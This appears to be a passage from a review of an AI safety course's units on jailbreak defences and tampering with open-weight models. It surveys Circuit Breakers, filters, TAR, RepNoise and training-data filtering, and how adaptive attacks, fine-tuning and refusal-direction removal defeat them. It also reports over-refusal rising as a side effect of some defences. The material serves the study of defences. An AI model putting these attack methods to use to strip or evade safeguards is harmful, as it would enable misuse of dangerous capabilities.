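Circuit Breakers change a model's internal activity, whereas a probe monitors it. Andy Zou led the work on both this defence and GCG. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), Zou, Phan and colleagues reasoned that attackers can phrase a request in endless ways, but every successful attack must lead the model to produce harmful content. They therefore trained the model so that its internal activity is disrupted once it starts to produce such content.

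The training uses one set of harmful text and one set of ordinary text, and minimises a loss with two parts:

L = a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + b · ‖k − k′‖

For harmful text, h is the original model's internal activity and h′ is the retrained model's. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The first part pushes h′ away from h until they are at right angles, where the maximum with zero stops the push. For ordinary text, k and k′ are the corresponding activities, and the second part keeps them close together so that the model stays useful. Training begins with all the weight on the first part and ends with equal weight on both.

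On Llama 3, the average success rate across ten conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. On Mistral, another open-weight model, it fell from 76.7% to 9.8%. General ability barely changed, but the share of harmless requests that Llama 3 refused rose from 2.2% to 6.2%.

The team also tried monitoring for harmful activity, using the same data. Attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 9.0% of the time on average with a linear probe and 3.1% with Circuit Breakers on the same tests. None of those attacks was designed to evade the probe.

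A month later, in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) improved one of the original attacks and raised its success rate against the two models from 15.7% and 9.6% to 100%. This attack feeds numbers directly into the model in place of words, so it matters mainly for open-weight models, whose safeguards an attacker could also remove by changing the weights. Their result did not show whether Circuit Breakers could withstand attacks written in ordinary text.

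### Attacks designed for the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They argued that researchers had forgotten the lesson of obfuscated gradients and other failed defences for image classifiers, and were testing new defences for language models on fixed lists of old attacks, or with generic algorithms on a small computing budget.

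For each defence, the team chose the attack type most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. Some attacks used gradients. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its successes to write better attacks. A third type kept the most promising prompts from each round and varied them. The team also held a contest with more than 500 people.

The original evaluations of most of the 12 defences reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. PIGuard, a filter that was one of the more resistant defences, still failed 71% of the time. In a comparison on selected cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

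Of the guide's six defences, the study included only Circuit Breakers, and attacks written in ordinary text succeeded against it 100% of the time. The team also broke PromptGuard, a small filter easily confused with Llama Guard. They tested ten of the twelve defences against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks, so the study has less direct evidence about jailbreaks than its title suggests.

The results still count against filters in general, but they don't show how well Constitutional Classifiers would do. Nasr and colleagues let their automated attacker see the filters' confidence scores and make as many attempts as it needed. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot wouldn't see those scores, and the company could notice the attempts and suspend the account. The researchers still consider filters useful as one part of a defence, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

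Nasr and colleagues also found that gradient attacks on text were still unreliable, much as Jain and colleagues had two years earlier. Attackers had other methods that worked better, so this unreliability did not protect language models as hoped.

### Can students learn which defences will last?

The unit gives some support to the makers' hope that students will learn to judge new defences. Students can learn from the perplexity filter and SmoothLLM to find the feature of an attack that a defence depends on, then ask whether an attacker needs it. GCG's strings are strange and fragile because of how the algorithm searches, but jailbreaks don't have to be strange or fragile. A student could therefore predict that both defences would work less well against fluent prompts.

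Circuit Breakers is a harder case because it passes this test. It targets harmful output, which the attacker wants and can't give up. A student who knew the rule and had reproduced the original results would probably have expected the defence to withstand attack. The guide's makers rate a 2024 paper by Zou and colleagues, probably this one, among those most relevant to existential risk.

Constitutional Classifiers have the best record of the six defences, partly because Anthropic pays people to break the system and can redesign the classifiers and train new ones when they succeed. A notebook can show how to train a classifier on synthetic data, but it can't easily reproduce a year of these attacks and repairs.

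Students who only replicate the original papers will get the same encouraging figures that misled the researchers. This unit would benefit from an exercise like the one on obfuscated gradients, where students work out why the defence fails. Nasr and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a defence to try to break it by hand, which a student can do without a large computing budget.

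## The unit on altering open-weight models

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can screen what users type, watch for repeated attacks and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then download a copy and run it themselves. The remaining safeguards are in the weights, which an attacker can change.

The danger depends on how capable the downloadable models are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each major open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark and counted back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months in the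 first part of 2026. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so their real lead could be longer.

A company that guards its best public model well therefore gains a few months before people can download a model about as capable. Open-weight models can already do serious damage. In October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that the leading developers of open-weight models rigorously check how dangerous their models are without safeguards.

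Open weights also have benefits, and the guide relies on them. Students can't compute gradients through a model they can only reach over the internet.

### Why safety training wears off

Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend largely on a single direction in its internal activity, so anyone who can change that activity can weaken the refusals. Fine-tuning can also erode safety training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this happens even when the new data is harmless, though to a lesser extent.

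The standard formula for fine-tuning helps explain the second finding. The training algorithm minimises

L = −Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ)

where uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ is the developer's standing instructions and aᵢ is the answer the model should learn to give. If every answer in the new data is a helpful one, nothing in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse. Qi and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The model may forget its earlier safety training, or training it to be more helpful may directly weaken its tendency to refuse.

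*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a related explanation, that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually just adds a thin "wrapper" over them. On this view, safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in place and teaches the model not to use it, so a little more training can make the model use it again.

One of the guide's two essays on tampering advises developers on keeping safety training intact. If a model loses its safety training by forgetting it, the obvious remedy is to include refusals in the new data, so that training rewards them too. Developers should also test the model again afterwards. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that fine-tunes a safe model into a chatbot for pupils and wrongly assumes it is still safe.

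The paper's own test would be a reasonable place for a developer to start. It has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rates each answer for harm from 1 to 5. The developer can compare the scores before and after fine-tuning. The test could still miss a backdoor, which is a risk if the training data came from someone else. None of this stops an attacker, who will leave out the refusals.

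### Training against simulated tampering

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applies the idea of adversarial training to the weights. Its method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), begins with an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous subjects such as bioweapons, this safeguard pushes the model's internal activity towards random directions, so that the model answers questions on them badly. Fine-tuning would normally undo this quickly.

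The second stage tries to make the safeguard last. It repeats the following cycle 750 times:

1. The algorithm simulates several attacks, each of which fine-tunes the current model for 64 steps on text about the dangerous subject.
2. It measures how well each attacked version predicts such text.
3. It works out which change in the weights would make the attacked versions worse at this.
4. It applies that change to the model as it was before the attacks, along with a correction that preserves ordinary ability.

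In symbols, TAR looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L₂(θ)

where attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack and E is the average over attacks. L₁ is low when the attacked model is bad at the dangerous subject, and L₂ is low when the unattacked model is still good at everything else. For biology, the team gave the first part four times the weight of the second.

The third step uses an approximation, because computing the exact gradient would require differentiating through all 64 steps of the attack. The algorithm writes the attacked weights as θ + d and treats d, the total change made by the attack, as fixed. It can then use the gradient at the attacked weights in place of the gradient at θ. BPDA used a similar approximation to break defences for image classifiers.

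The choice of L₁ mattered. When the team maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to make that loss enormous for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Maximising entropy worked better. Entropy is highest when the attacked model spreads its probability evenly over all possible next tokens, which means it is guessing. This defence eventually lasted through the whole simulated attack.

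L₂ also has two parts. One is the usual loss for predicting harmless text. The other is the squared distance between the model's internal activity on that text and its activity before the second stage, much like the term that preserves ordinary behaviour in Circuit Breakers.

The team tested TAR on Llama 3 with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and hacking, where guessing scores 25%. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, and compared TAR with other methods, including an earlier one called RMU:

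| Accuracy | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 70.5% | 47.8% | 46.4% |
| RMU, after attack | 64.9% | 46.0% | 42.2% |
| TAR, before attack | 28.1% | 28.4% | 23.6% |
| TAR, after attack | 35.2% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| General knowledge, no safeguard | 67.3% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| General knowledge, TAR | 54.7% | 56.5% | 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR kept nearly all of its protection, while RMU lost nearly all of its. But TAR also caused a large drop in general knowledge, averaging 10.6 points. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals was much less effective. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded against it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model and 84.8% for one with Circuit Breakers.

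### Testing the safeguards again

The guide's other essay has the same subject as *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in December 2024. Qi and colleagues retested TAR and a similar defence, RepNoise, and found that small changes in the test could reverse the result. Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, had earlier helped expose the problem of obfuscated gradients.

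The simplest problem was that RepNoise's original test didn't account for chance. Fine-tuning usually shuffles the training examples, and their order affects how well an attack works. The original test didn't shuffle them, so every run was the same. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates they tried, the worst run left a model with RepNoise about as harmful as one without it.

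They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR's biology safeguard. TAR's designers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised accuracy to about 45%. They ran each attack five times, and the best run of each passed 60%. A single run can easily miss such a weakness. An attack that works 30% of the time will probably fail in a single test, but an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of at least one success.

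Attacks also generally worked more reliably with a widely used fine-tuning library than with the designers' own test code. Another flaw in RepNoise's test was that about three-quarters of its examples also appeared in the data used for training and attacks.

When attacks on TAR did fail, the cause often seemed to be unstable training. The loss shot up in the first few steps, probably because very large updates had damaged the model. A steadier training schedule avoided this and consistently recovered most of the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had chosen entropy to avoid a defence that worked only at the start of an attack, but these results suggest they only partly succeeded.

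The test format also made the first public version of TAR look more effective than it was. The model scored at chance when its answer was taken to be the answer letter with the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues asked the questions in the model's normal chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out the answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. The second version fixed this weakness but became overcautious about harmless biology questions.

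Averaging the results hid another failure. The version of TAR's results that they examined covered 28 attacks, but only two used a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and trains a small set of added weights. Both teams found that this kind of fine-tuning broke the safeguard. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is about 28%, which looks excellent even though an attacker needs only one of the two successful attacks.

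In their most revealing test, they fine-tuned TAR on harmless text that its designers had wanted it to remember, and it regained most of its accuracy on the dangerous subject. Harmless text can't teach a model dangerous facts, so the model must never have lost them. This result fits the idea that fine-tuning adds only a wrapper, and the test gives researchers a good way to check claims that a model has "unlearned" something.

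Qi and colleagues want researchers to report the worst result over several runs, use well-tested software and adaptive attacks, and check for side effects. They also want researchers to claim only what their tests support. As an example, they cite a rating for safes that certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

The TAR paper once claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but the current version claims resistance to hundreds and cites the criticism. TAR still made some attacks harder, and two broken defences don't show that durable safeguards are impossible.

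### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If dangerous knowledge stays in a model even when it is hidden, a developer could try to keep the model from learning it in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by filtering the data used for the model's original training.

The researchers used a language model to extract a list of key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

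O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous subject and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. They were substantially resistant to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, the test that TAR failed, didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breakers.

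This is stronger evidence of durability than TAR has, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and the forum essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that it cost about $200. The essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how resistance changes as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since the research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

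A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding Circuit Breakers helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and information in the prompt together. The researchers note that a person who can find the information with a search tool may not gain much from the model.

Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and models' willingness to help with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise facts found in a small share of documents, not general tendencies. If so, it may do little against hacking, where much of the danger comes from ordinary programming skill. Their experiments covered only small models, multiple-choice questions and one area of biology.

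Work in 2026 has focused on better tests. *TamperTest* tracks a model's safety and ability throughout fine-tuning. Measuring only before and after can miss how a safeguard breaks down, and an attacker can stop at whichever step gives the most useful model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity using far fewer resources.

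The guide's announced contents don't mention filtering training data, although *Deep Ignorance*, a paper on the method, came out in August 2025, before the guide's first major release. Students couldn't train a model on filtered data from scratch, but O'Brien and colleagues have released theirs. In a notebook, students could fine-tune two models on Wikipedia text, one filtered and one with Circuit Breakers, and check which regains the dangerous knowledge.
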